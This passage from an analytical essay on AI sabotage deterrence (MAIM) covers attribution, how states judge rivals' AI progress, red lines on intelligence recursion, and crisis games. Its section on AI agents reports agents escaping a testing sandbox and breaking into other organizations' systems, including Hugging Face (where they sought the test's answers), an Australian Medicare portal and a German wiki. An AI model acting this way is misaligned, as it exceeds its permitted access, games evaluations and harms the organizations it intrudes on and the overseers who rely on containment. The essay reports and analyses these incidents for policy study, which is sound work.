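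If C becomes more aggressive and attacks in four years out of ten, the same evidence means only a 32 percent chance that A is guilty and a 63 percent chance that C is. B will retaliate against C, even when A made the attack. A then has less to fear, so it attacks more often, which makes C look slightly less suspicious.

This has a limit. Baliga and colleagues proved that the model always has a single equilibrium, because suspicion depends on how aggressive each state is relative to the others. If every state attacked twice as often, none would find it easier to hide its attacks among the others'.

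They conclude that a country cannot deter its rivals one at a time. If the United States concentrated on China and Russia, other states would attack more. China and Russia would then be less suspect, which would give them new opportunities to attack. The earlier calculations of the unilateralist's curse assumed that each state's chance of attacking stayed the same as more states became able to act. If attribution is poor, that chance may rise too.

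Baliga and colleagues also found that attackers are more likely to imitate states that are aggressive or whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. The choice of North Korea in 2018 fits this finding. It suggests that a state that announced a policy of sabotaging AI projects would be easier to frame.

### How better detection can backfire

In the model, reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence. Catching more attacks also strengthens it if this does not affect how well the defender can identify the attacker. But catching more attacks whose origin is hard to identify can weaken deterrence.

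Suppose B's alarm sounds after 90 percent of A's attacks but only 5 percent of C's, the same rate as when nobody has attacked. If A and C each attack in one year out of ten, an alarm means a 67 percent chance that A attacked, and B retaliates. B then buys a better sensor that also catches 90 percent of C's attacks but does not distinguish between the two attackers. An alarm now means a 41 percent chance that A attacked and the same chance that C did. That is too uncertain for B to retaliate against either, so A is no longer deterred.

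Seeking too much certainty can have a similar effect. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that A is guilty when an alarm goes off, and B retaliates after every alarm. A longer investigation would prove A's guilt in a third of cases and lower the probability to 40 percent in the rest. If B retaliated only with proof, A would go unpunished for about 44 percent of the attacks that B would otherwise have punished.

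But B would also stop retaliating against A for things A had not done. Such mistakes previously accounted for 40 percent of B's retaliation. Baliga and colleagues treat the change as a setback because it weakens deterrence, but a government more worried about accidental escalation could reasonably welcome the change.

The defender does better if it can commit to a policy in advance. It should then retaliate more after some kinds of attack, but may do best to retaliate less when the attacker's identity is especially unclear. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), a shorter article for policymakers by the same three scholars, recommends retaliating aggressively when the origins of an attack are clear and showing restraint when they are not.

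The model ends once the defender has retaliated, so it doesn't account for a wrongly accused state striking back. It also assumes that the defender knows how aggressive each suspect tends to be and updates its beliefs correctly. Officials in a crisis may do neither, and the investigators in Solar Sunrise seem to have given too much weight to the most obvious enemy.

### AI agents that break in without orders

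In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) became a new source of confusion when they began breaking into other organizations' computers, though nobody had told them to.

On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said the attack was different from anything it had handled before. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not yet know which model was behind it, according to SecurityBrief UK.

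Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents were its own. According to SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*, OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what was meant to be a restricted environment. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. People familiar with the investigation said OpenAI had not noticed the intrusion until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had been alerted, iTnews reported in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Outside researchers later found that OpenAI's agents had been probing the site since May, CNA reported in September.

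A more serious case diplomatically began on June 19, when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Somebody had asked the agent to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

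| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old agent runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips |
| September 11 | Government staff notice the email |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |

The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24. He said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, but told OpenAI's chief executive that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government, SBS News reported.

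OpenAI was slow to disclose other cases as well. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has also disclosed that its software broke into other companies' networks during internal testing. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) links to a September 9 Reuters report on a fourth such incident, involving an early version of Claude.

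No public report suggests that anyone mistook any of these intrusions for an attack by a state, so they differ from Solar Sunrise, where that did happen. In the Medicare case, the government noticed nothing until OpenAI wrote to it, so there was no false alarm. The incidents are still evidence that intrusions can happen without anyone ordering them and can go unexplained for weeks.

Still, the Medicare breach suggests how one could happen. If Australian officials had discovered the intrusion in June and asked OpenAI about it, the company might have honestly but wrongly denied responsibility, because it seems to have identified the incident only in its later review. Diplomats normally have to judge whether a denial is honest, but here that would not have told them whether it was true.

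Australia is an American ally, and Albanese could phone OpenAI's chief executive. The conversation would be harder if an American company's agent had entered a Chinese government system. Chinese investigators might correctly trace the intrusion to the company but wrongly conclude that the American government had ordered it. Patell and Guest pointed out that some Chinese military researchers already associate private American laboratories with state power. This error does not fit neatly into the model's three categories, because the defender would have detected a real intrusion and correctly identified its source, but mistaken an accident for a deliberate act.

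AI can also mislead investigators. Biddle describes a CNN report that an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Hugging Face, however, successfully detected and analyzed the July intrusion largely with its own AI. Investigators are likely to want such help as intrusions become faster and more frequent, but they will need to check the output.

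### Does MAIM need attribution?

Wildeford and Delaney write that nuclear deterrence worked partly because a state under nuclear attack would know where to direct its response. They argue that attacks using AI would be much harder to attribute, because an advanced system could imitate another country's coding style and methods, and an autonomous swarm might have no clear operator to punish.

Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that MAIM does not need attribution is persuasive about the decision to start a project. A state considering a bid for dominance cares about the total chance that somebody will stop it. If three rivals each had an independent 60 percent chance of disabling the project, it would fail about 94 percent of the time, whether or not the state could tell which rival was responsible.

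Hendrycks and Khoja also want sabotage to send the victim a message, however, which is harder to do anonymously. They suggest that rivals apply escalating measures to communicate their discomfort, and write that early steps can themselves signal "that a line has been crossed". If the victim blames a faulty chip, it receives no message. If it recognizes sabotage but cannot identify the saboteur, it does not know whose red line it crossed or whom to negotiate with. The saboteur could claim responsibility, but it would then lose the protection of secrecy.

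Wildeford and Delaney's objection is much stronger when applied to the aftermath of the attack. A victim that knows who sabotaged its project can respond proportionately or negotiate with the right government. If it is unsure, it may do nothing, punish its main rival on suspicion, or treat several states as enemies. MAIM's advocates cannot assume that the victim will do nothing just because the threat was intended only to stop the project.

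Poor attribution also makes sabotage more tempting, including sabotage of harmless projects. In the earlier example, a state's action threshold was R/(eV), where R is the loss the attacker expects from attacking. Suppose the threshold is 10 percent when the victim is certain to identify the attacker, and R consists entirely of expected retaliation. If the chance of identification is only one in five, R falls by four-fifths and the threshold drops to 2 percent. That equals the base rate in the example, so the state would hardly need a warning before attacking.

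Under MAIM, threats of sabotage are more credible when the saboteur expects to escape blame, but that expectation also removes much of the restraint on mistaken attacks. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American policy document raised the possibility of nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A state that expected to remain anonymous would have less reason to fear such retaliation. If the victim instead blamed an innocent third country, that country might face the response.

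The United States did not retaliate when hackers stole military and space data from its networks in the early 2000s, in a series of intrusions called Titan Rain. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes this restraint to uncertainty about who was responsible. But the hackers only copied files, so the United States could keep using them. A government that lost an AI cluster it considered vital to its survival might be less willing to wait for proof. In 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, apparently the first time a state had answered a cyber threat with immediate military force. Israel and Hamas were already enemies, so Israel had less to lose from a mistake than the United States or China would.

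## How well states can judge a rival's AI progress

A state deciding whether to sabotage a rival's AI project must judge unfinished work from outside, without the broken equipment that investigators can examine after an attack. Under MAIM, the state most fears an intelligence recursion, but most of what it can observe is only loosely related to one.

### Visible and hidden signs

Satellites can photograph a datacenter from the day builders clear the ground. Suppliers and power companies keep records of what goes into it, job advertisements suggest what a company is working on, and anyone can test a model once it is on sale.

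Jason Ross Arnold argues in a 2025 AI Frontiers article that the MAIM proposal relies too heavily on compute, chips and datacenters. He thinks new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter just as much and are much harder to see from outside.

| Sign | What outsiders can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Datacenter construction | Its size and roughly when it will open | Whether it will train models, run experiments or serve customers |
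| Power supply | An upper limit on how much computing is possible | How efficiently the algorithms use it |
| Chip purchases | The number and quality of the chips | Which project uses them |
| Hiring | Which fields a company is expanding | What its staff discover, and how much of their work AI does |
| Released models | What the company could do some months ago | What its newest internal model can do |

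Suppose two laboratories each have 100,000 chips, but one has algorithms that need only a quarter as much computing to get the same result. The laboratory with the better algorithms can do what the other would need 400,000 chips to do, although satellite images of the two datacenters might look identical.

Released models are better evidence of ability, but they are out of date. According to the GPT-4 system card (2023), OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022. It released the model seven months later.

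An intelligence recursion might be especially hard to spot, because AI agents that do research can run on the same chips, in the same buildings, as AI agents that serve customers. Training is easier to distinguish because it causes sudden swings in power demand. A foreign intelligence service with access to grid data might therefore detect a big training run, but it would not know whether people or AI systems had designed the model.

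Arnold describes how a state could overestimate or underestimate a rival's AI progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Or they might miss a powerful new model architecture because nothing about the datacenters had changed.

The United States and China also differ in how easily they can learn about each other's AI progress. Arnold thinks Chinese spies have an easier task, since security at American laboratories is lax and an open society puts more limits on counterintelligence. Chinese companies would be harder to infiltrate, but they increasingly publish their models for anyone to download and study. American analysts may therefore know a good deal about what Chinese models can do but much less about what the companies are working on next.

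### The surprise at DeepSeek-R1

Arnold's main example of a warning failure is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model then on sale, and DeepSeek appeared to have built it very cheaply. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

Arnold cites a report in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek's model had surprised them. The site inferred that American intelligence agencies had not looked into DeepSeek closely enough to give a warning. That may be right, but officials can also be surprised because they ignored a warning.

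Analysts had public evidence of DeepSeek's progress for about two months before the markets reacted, so secrecy does not explain the surprise. DeepSeek put a preview of its reasoning model online in November 2024. In December it released V3, the model on which it built R1, along with a detailed technical report.

Rival states would have struggled to tell how much DeepSeek had spent on its V3 and R1 models. In V3's technical report, DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators treated it as the cost of the whole project. At the end of January 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia GPUs and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion. In September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into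 R1 had cost only $294,000. The highest of these costs is more than 5,000 times the lowest, but all three could be correct because one covers the company's servers, another a single training run and the third only the last stage of training.

These later findings support only part of Arnold's argument. He wrote that R1 had needed much less infrastructure than leading American models, and the final run for V3 used only 2,048 GPUs, about an eighth as many as Meta used for Llama 3. Analysts who looked only for enormous training clusters could have missed that run. But if SemiAnalysis was right that DeepSeek had access to a great deal of hardware, compute is a better guide to a rival's progress than the headlines of January 2025 implied, because analysts who followed the company's chip purchases would have had good reason to take it seriously.

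R1 is also an imperfect example of the danger that MAIM is meant to prevent, which is a rival about to gain a decisive lead. DeepSeek was catching up, which is easier than finding a new method first. American officials missed its progress toward a kind of model that OpenAI had shown four months earlier.

The case shows how a missed warning can lead to a false alarm. An official who believed a Chinese company had matched the best American work for less than $6 million might well have feared it would soon pull far ahead. The more accurate explanation, that a well-equipped company had used its chips efficiently, was less alarming but took longer to emerge.

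### Speed, dispersed research and spying

Arnold gives three more reasons why states would misjudge each other. One is that AI could advance too fast for intelligence services to follow. He refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes far beyond human ability within minutes, hours or days.

AI progress has not been that fast so far. The public signs of R1 appeared over about two months, and officials had time to notice them. But slow analysis can leave a state nearly as badly informed as fast progress can. A three-month-old report misses six months of progress at the old rate if a rival's research has doubled in speed, and two and a half years if it has become ten times as fast.

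Arnold also expects research to be spread across many laboratories and sites. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing advanced models, and some allied countries have their own. So far, this dispersal has hindered spies more than satellite surveillance, because the largest training runs still need big, concentrated clusters. The UAE's redesign of its largest AI campus suggests that fear of attack may change this.

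Watching more laboratories also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the invented 5 percent yearly chance applies independently to each of 12 laboratories, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 percent.

Finally, spying can itself cause escalation. A victim may mistake an intruder for a saboteur. Arnold also points out that the access needed to check on a rival's progress is useful for stealing its work. A state might tolerate the checking, as the superpowers tacitly tolerated some espionage during the Cold War, but it would have trouble allowing that without also allowing theft. The risk of escalation is plausible, but no public case shows spying on an AI laboratory leading to a military crisis.

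Arnold adds that states might spread false information to make their progress look slower than it is. Under MAIM they would have a strong reason to, because a project that looks advanced may attract sabotage. The same incentive makes honest reassurance less useful to rivals, because a laboratory about to start an intelligence recursion would say it was nowhere near one, just as a laboratory years away would.

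### Intelligence recursion as a red line

*Superintelligence Strategy* names intelligence recursion as an activity worth deterring. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish it from research in which AI only assists people. In a post quoted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Hendrycks gave the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. He expected this to take months and thought rivals could detect and disrupt it.

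MIRI's April 2025 essay sets three conditions for a good red line. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, the state making the threat must be able to monitor the line, and that state must be able to explain clearly where the line is. The essay argues that recursion does poorly on all three.

One objection to drawing the line at AI systems capable of recursion is that it comes too late. Once such systems are at work, a rival may have very little time to react before they produce something decisive, such as a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. MIRI calls this the latest point at which a state could react. Most governments would accept autonomous software development, which is only a short step from recursion.

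It is also unclear at what point a rival's AI progress would justify an attack. AI already helps researchers, and MIRI expects that help to grow smoothly. A company could keep giving AI a little more of the work without ever taking a step large enough to justify an attack. Strategists call this "salami slicing", and it also complicates American efforts to deter China from gradually increasing its pressure on Taiwan.

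A simple model shows why the timing would be hard to judge. Suppose AI does a share *a* of research work instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace. Research then becomes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. Automating half the work makes research twice as fast, automating 90 percent makes it ten times as fast, and 95 percent makes it 20 times as fast. An outside observer who could estimate the automated share only to within five percentage points could not tell the last two cases apart.

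The model's estimates of the later gains are too high, because experiments still take computing time however quickly AI can plan them. The model gives some support to each side. Warnings come late because most of the acceleration happens when automation is nearly complete. But the acceleration is modest until then, so a state has less reason to attack a project that has automated only half its research.

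Moving the red line earlier, to the development of models *capable* of recursion, would create other problems. MIRI notes that a model built to be good at programming will probably also be good at AI research, so a ban on one would restrict the other. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and further training or better tools can make it much more capable after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge the model's capabilities through espionage, when even its developers are uncertain of them.

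Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line, but can get them only by threatening to respond when the rival crosses it. The state could instead threaten assets that have no clear connection with dangerous AI. MIRI describes this as a form of blackmail that states would have reason to resist, and it would widen the conflict before anyone had established that a dangerous project existed.

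Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, rather than the days or weeks some critics fear. That would leave rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" the project. If the time proved too short, they say, the inspections that MAIM encourages could still help states enforce an earlier line.

Whether months are enough time for a rival to respond depends on how quickly it notices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival's intelligence service needs three months to detect a recursion and its government needs another six to prepare sabotage. If the recursion takes a year, the government has three months to spare. If it takes six months, the government is too late unless it prepared the attack in advance, and even then it has only three months to check the warning. The projections are also guesses about something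 that has never happened.

Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would be useless, but they think states could start with a somewhat vague line and clarify it through continuing talks.

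This is a fair answer to the claim that vague threats cannot deter, because a laboratory that does not know exactly where the line is may stay well away from it. But the examples involve uncertainty about how a state would respond, whereas the problem with recursion is uncertainty about what has happened. A failure of the American power grid would be obvious without spying. When a law says "reasonable", a court hears evidence from both sides before deciding, but under MAIM each rival would apply the vague standard itself, with whatever evidence it had.

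MIRI would prefer an earlier red line, based on advanced chip manufacturing or the concentration of chips in datacenters. States could observe these much more easily, so they would make fewer mistakes about whether a rival had crossed the line. But this line would cover many projects that pose no immediate danger, and companies have already built very large clusters. MIRI acknowledges that such a line would delay some of AI's benefits. Deliberately restricting harmless work along with dangerous work is probably acceptable only if states agree to it.

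### What the laboratories reported in late 2026

In the fall of 2026, even insiders seemed to disagree about how much AI was speeding up AI research, though they had far better information than a foreign intelligence service would normally have.

In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the pace of research at Anthropic. It found that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and said that Anthropic's own August report had understated the acceleration.

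Anthropic redacted key evidence from the public version of the assessment, so readers had to take much of it on trust. The company then declared that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had already observed.

Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not accelerated significantly, but in November its chief called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

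These statements may be more compatible than they look. METR assessed one company's progress on well-specified tasks, while Google DeepMind described its own progress and may have measured different skills. "Recursive self-improvement" can also mean only that AI helps build its successors, a much looser standard than the fully automated research that Hendrycks and Khoja would treat as a red line. AI could also write nearly all of a company's code without speeding up research much. In the simple model above, if writing code took up a quarter of researchers' time, automating all of it would make research only a third faster.

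A foreign service that collected all these documents could reasonably conclude that AI was contributing to research at both companies and that progress at Anthropic had sped up. It would have little evidence that either company had started a full recursion. In the simple model, automating only half the work doubles the speed. The service could not tell from public evidence how soon a full recursion might begin.

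Anthropic's announcement would be particularly easy to misread. A company close to a full recursion would probably make such a statement, but so might one that merely expected rapid progress. If the first were twice as likely to make it, an official who had put the chance that Anthropic was close to a full recursion at 2 percent should raise that estimate only to about 4 percent. An official who read only that Anthropic had met a threshold for AI-accelerated research might raise it much further.

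The redactions could also mislead. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep such details from competitors, but analysts who already believed the United States was hiding a breakout might treat the missing pages as proof, as American analysts did with missing evidence in Iraq.

The episode also tests MIRI's point about gradual change. If "AI-accelerated progress" had been a red line, governments reading the same documents could honestly have disagreed about whether and when Anthropic crossed it. One could have chosen August, when Anthropic's report understated the acceleration, and another November, when the company announced that it had met its own threshold. A third could have decided that Anthropic had not crossed the line at all, because the announcement was based on a forecast.

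Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that their threshold is full automation, which none of these statements described. A rival using that threshold would not have mistakenly attacked Anthropic in 2026. But it would have had to keep waiting for a change whose timing even METR, which saw more than the public did, might find hard to determine.

### The Chinese ship that nearly became a target

States may use AI to help interpret this mass of ambiguous evidence, but AI can introduce its own errors. In September 2026, CNN reported that one such error had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship (Lillis and Cohen 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

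The incident happened that spring, during the war with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command was examining intelligence from the command's Pacific branch about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst entered the intelligence into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified intercepts from government databases. The chatbot's output wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

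The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Schuler (2026) observed in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence.

Armed U.S. personnel were preparing to intercept and board a Chinese ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials took a closer look at the report on its cargo. They discovered that the analyst had used AI to produce the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the ship continued on its voyage.

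One of CNN's sources called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The claim about war is harder to assess. Boarding the ship would have caused a serious dispute, but China might have responded with protests rather than force.

All the evidence comes from anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes enough of CNN's article to show how many sources supported each detail. Four described the plan to intercept the ship, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were in the air. ynet's summary attributes all of this to all four, which overstates the support for the boarding and aircraft details. Several outlets carried the story within days, but they repeated CNN's report without independently confirming it.

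CNN also could not determine what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say where the ship was going. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions. The basic account is believable because several people familiar with the incident agreed on it, but nobody has published the report itself or the analyst's exchange with the chatbot.

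It is also unclear what kind of error the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive says it made up its conclusion and calls this a hallucination, the usual term for a language model stating something false that has no basis in its sources. CNN's text says only that it misidentified the material. If the chatbot invented the cargo, checking its conclusion against the manifest might have exposed the error at once. But if it misread an ambiguous description, a hurried human analyst could have made the same mistake.

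### How far the ship case applies to AI projects

The ship case resembles a false alarm about a rival's AI in that the supposed threat was a weapons program, the evidence was technical, and the people preparing to act had seen a report that looked reliable but not the original data.

But if American forces had boarded the ship, they would have learned within hours that the report about its cargo was wrong, and they could have apologized. A state that sabotaged a datacenter might never find out whether the project inside had been dangerous. The officials also had a specific claim to check about what the ship was carrying. A claim that a rival is six months from a recursion is a forecast, and it is much harder to find the single mistaken step in a forecast.

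The war made the error more dangerous. American forces were already fighting Iran, partly over its nuclear program, so a suspicious cargo fitted what they expected to find. They also had aircraft and boarding teams nearby. A decision to sabotage an AI project would probably take longer and involve more senior officials, who might ask more questions. But fear that a breakout was imminent could create similar pressure.

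The correction is more encouraging, because once officials found out how the analyst had produced the report, they could distrust it without knowing what was on the ship. A government could check intelligence about AI progress the same way, by requiring every report to state which conclusions came from a model and which documents support them. According to Schuler, the Pentagon's principles already require its AI systems to be traceable, but CNN found that different organizations used different systems and safeguards, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

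Biddle stresses that a person supervised the chatbot in the ship case. The analyst chose the question, read the answer and decided to circulate it. Human supervision is therefore a weak safeguard if the supervisor trusts the machine or has no time to check it. Supervision worked later, when other people with a strong reason to look for mistakes examined the report.

### Errors from AI-assisted analysis

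The Maritime Executive says that CNN's sources knew of comparable earlier errors but gave no figures. One near miss and some unspecified earlier mistakes are not enough to establish an error rate. Nobody outside the government knows how many correct reports analysts wrote with AI in the same months, or how often analysts made equally serious errors without it.

Even a low rate of false claims could matter because AI lets analysts write so many reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they write 50,000 a year and that one in 1,000 contains a false claim serious enough to justify military action. If reviewers caught 98 percent of those 50 reports, one would still get through each year.

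Using AI could also make separate reports less independent. If two analysts ask the same model about a rival laboratory, they may get the same wrong answer and each think the other has confirmed it. Governments that use the same commercial model could share an error too.

AI progress may be an unusually hard subject for AI models to assess. Their training data stop at some date, so a model that can't search for newer material may describe a rival's laboratory as it was a year earlier, which would tend to cause missed warnings. The data also include many predictions, rumors and works of fiction about machines that escape control, and a model that gave these too much weight could encourage false alarms. Nobody has published a good measurement of either effect.

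Intelligence services still have good reasons to use AI. A service watching a dozen laboratories has more documents than its staff can read, and the signs of DeepSeek's progress were public for weeks before most officials noticed. A tool that flagged the V3 report to them, along with its caveat about costs, could have prevented both the surprise and the exaggerated reaction. AI can also list ordinary commercial explanations for a new datacenter, which should help correct officials' tendency to overestimate the chance that a suspicion is true.

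American policy currently favors speed. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to make AI part of most military work and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Officials told CNN that the United States must not fall behind in case it one day had to fight China. Some of those barriers are presumably needless reviews that slow analysts down, but the closer look that stopped the boarding also took time.

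## Crisis games and experiments

No AI breakout has happened, but researchers can study how leaders might respond to one by asking people to play leaders in an invented crisis. Armed forces have long used such games to rehearse wars. A game can show planners options they had overlooked. It can also serve as an experiment if its organizers run it many times and change one feature at a time, though most games about AI have been much less controlled.

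### Sabotage in games about the AI race

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game that a group of academics has been developing since 2019. Players take the roles of government leaders and company executives. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that fall behind in the game sometimes use military action to stop whoever is ahead. The article appeared just before Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM in March 2025, so these players weren't following that proposal. This gives some support to the view that MAIM is a forecast of what states would do anyway.

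*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 AI race games. It reports that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. These are facilitators' impressions, not results from a controlled comparison, so they are a poor guide to how often a real government would attack. The rules also affect how players behave, since they have good reason to attack the leader if a game makes second place nearly worthless.

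MIRI's essay on MAIM similarly says that players in AI tabletop exercises often choose covert sabotage, which slows both sides but stops neither. As an invented example, suppose the leader needs 12 more months to build a superintelligence and its rival needs 18. If each halves the other's speed, they will need 24 and 36 months. The leader still wins, but the two states spend an extra year attacking each other, with many more chances to misread an accident or blame the wrong party. The delay also gives safety researchers another year to work.

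MIRI makes this observation from informal games in passing, not as the result of a study. It fits the formal model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), in which mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, but the model and the games may share the same assumptions.

Published accounts of crisis games tend to be anecdotal. One player described two games. In the first, an unusually cautious and competent American government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the cautious and competent power and considered American dominance as unacceptable as a catastrophe caused by AI, and the AIs won easily. The player thought China had much less leverage because the United States had more computing power and international influence. The second result is discouraging for MAIM, which relies on a rival like this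 China to restrain the leader, but it comes from a single game.

RAND has built a two-player game, Breakwater, specifically about the danger of instability. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) gives an overview and "initial observations" of the game. The two-player format suits the problem of mutual fear between Washington and Beijing, but it cannot show what happens when a third state receives its own warning and acts on it.

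### How officials respond when time seems short

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of "Day After" simulations, in which policymakers and others respond to a sudden disruption caused by advanced AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario. Participants acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, and had to respond to an attack whose source was unclear.

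Attribution was one of the participants' main needs. They also thought a good response would depend on work done before the crisis. Smith and colleagues list three priorities: rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan. Rich Girven of RAND found related themes across six runs of the center's exercises, including the need for credible technical verification and the need to act quickly. These needs can conflict because verification takes time.

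In another RAND exercise, participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

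The earlier calculation about waiting implies that two officials with the same evidence can disagree about whether to attack because they disagree about the deadline. The finding about procedures is more worrying, because an official in a hurry may skip the closer look at the intelligence that led officials to stop the boarding of the Chinese ship in 2026.

The exercises show what participants recommend, which may differ from what they would order. All the participants also played the American side, so nobody played a rival who might misinterpret the American response.

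Serving politicians occasionally take part in such games. In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, hosted a tabletop exercise about a war over Taiwan. Members of the House of Representatives weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). A single session can teach lawmakers about a problem, but the organizers would have had to run the game again with simulated bombing instead of cyberattacks to learn whether the lawmakers would have responded differently.

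### The firebreak between cyber and physical attacks

In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider gave Americans descriptions of hypothetical attacks on the United States and asked how the country should respond. They varied the means of attack while keeping the effects the same. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against an air strike that did equal harm, so they were not judging by the damage alone.

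Kreps and Schneider call this gap a firebreak, after the strips of cleared land that stop forest fires from spreading. If governments share the public's attitude, disabling a datacenter by hacking would carry less risk of war than destroying the same machines with a missile. Actions on the lower rungs of the MAIM escalation ladder would then be safer than the damage they cause suggests.

More expert players have behaved similarly in other games. Schneider reviewed strategic war games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016 and found that players seldom retaliated against cyberattacks. They were also reluctant to launch their own, because they feared escalation.

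The firebreak may not hold if people die. Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed television news reports of invented terrorist attacks to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), they found that only lethal cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation. Sabotage that delays a training run would probably kill nobody, but sabotage of the power supply might cut electricity to a hospital.

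These surveys also leave out much of what makes AI sabotage dangerous. Respondents learned that an attack had happened, but the owner of a failed datacenter might not know whether it was attacked. Respondents also judged a single event, whereas leaders might be less patient after a year of suspicious failures. And the public may have little influence over the response to covert sabotage, because it may never hear about the attack.

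### What players do with hidden access

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, describes a much larger game. Its 580 players worked in small groups, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with another. All groups faced the same crisis, but their cyber capabilities and vulnerabilities differed. Some had secret access that could disable the enemy's nuclear command and control, the system through which leaders send orders to their nuclear forces. Some learned that their own system was vulnerable. Others were in both situations or neither.

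In theory, either secret access or vulnerability could encourage a first strike. In the attack game described earlier, raising the payoff for striking a waiting rival, as secret access might, lowered the threshold for attack from 55 to 29 percent. Vulnerability would lower it by the same amount if it reduced the payoff for waiting and being struck from −10 to −20. A rational player should therefore find the two changes equally good reasons to strike.

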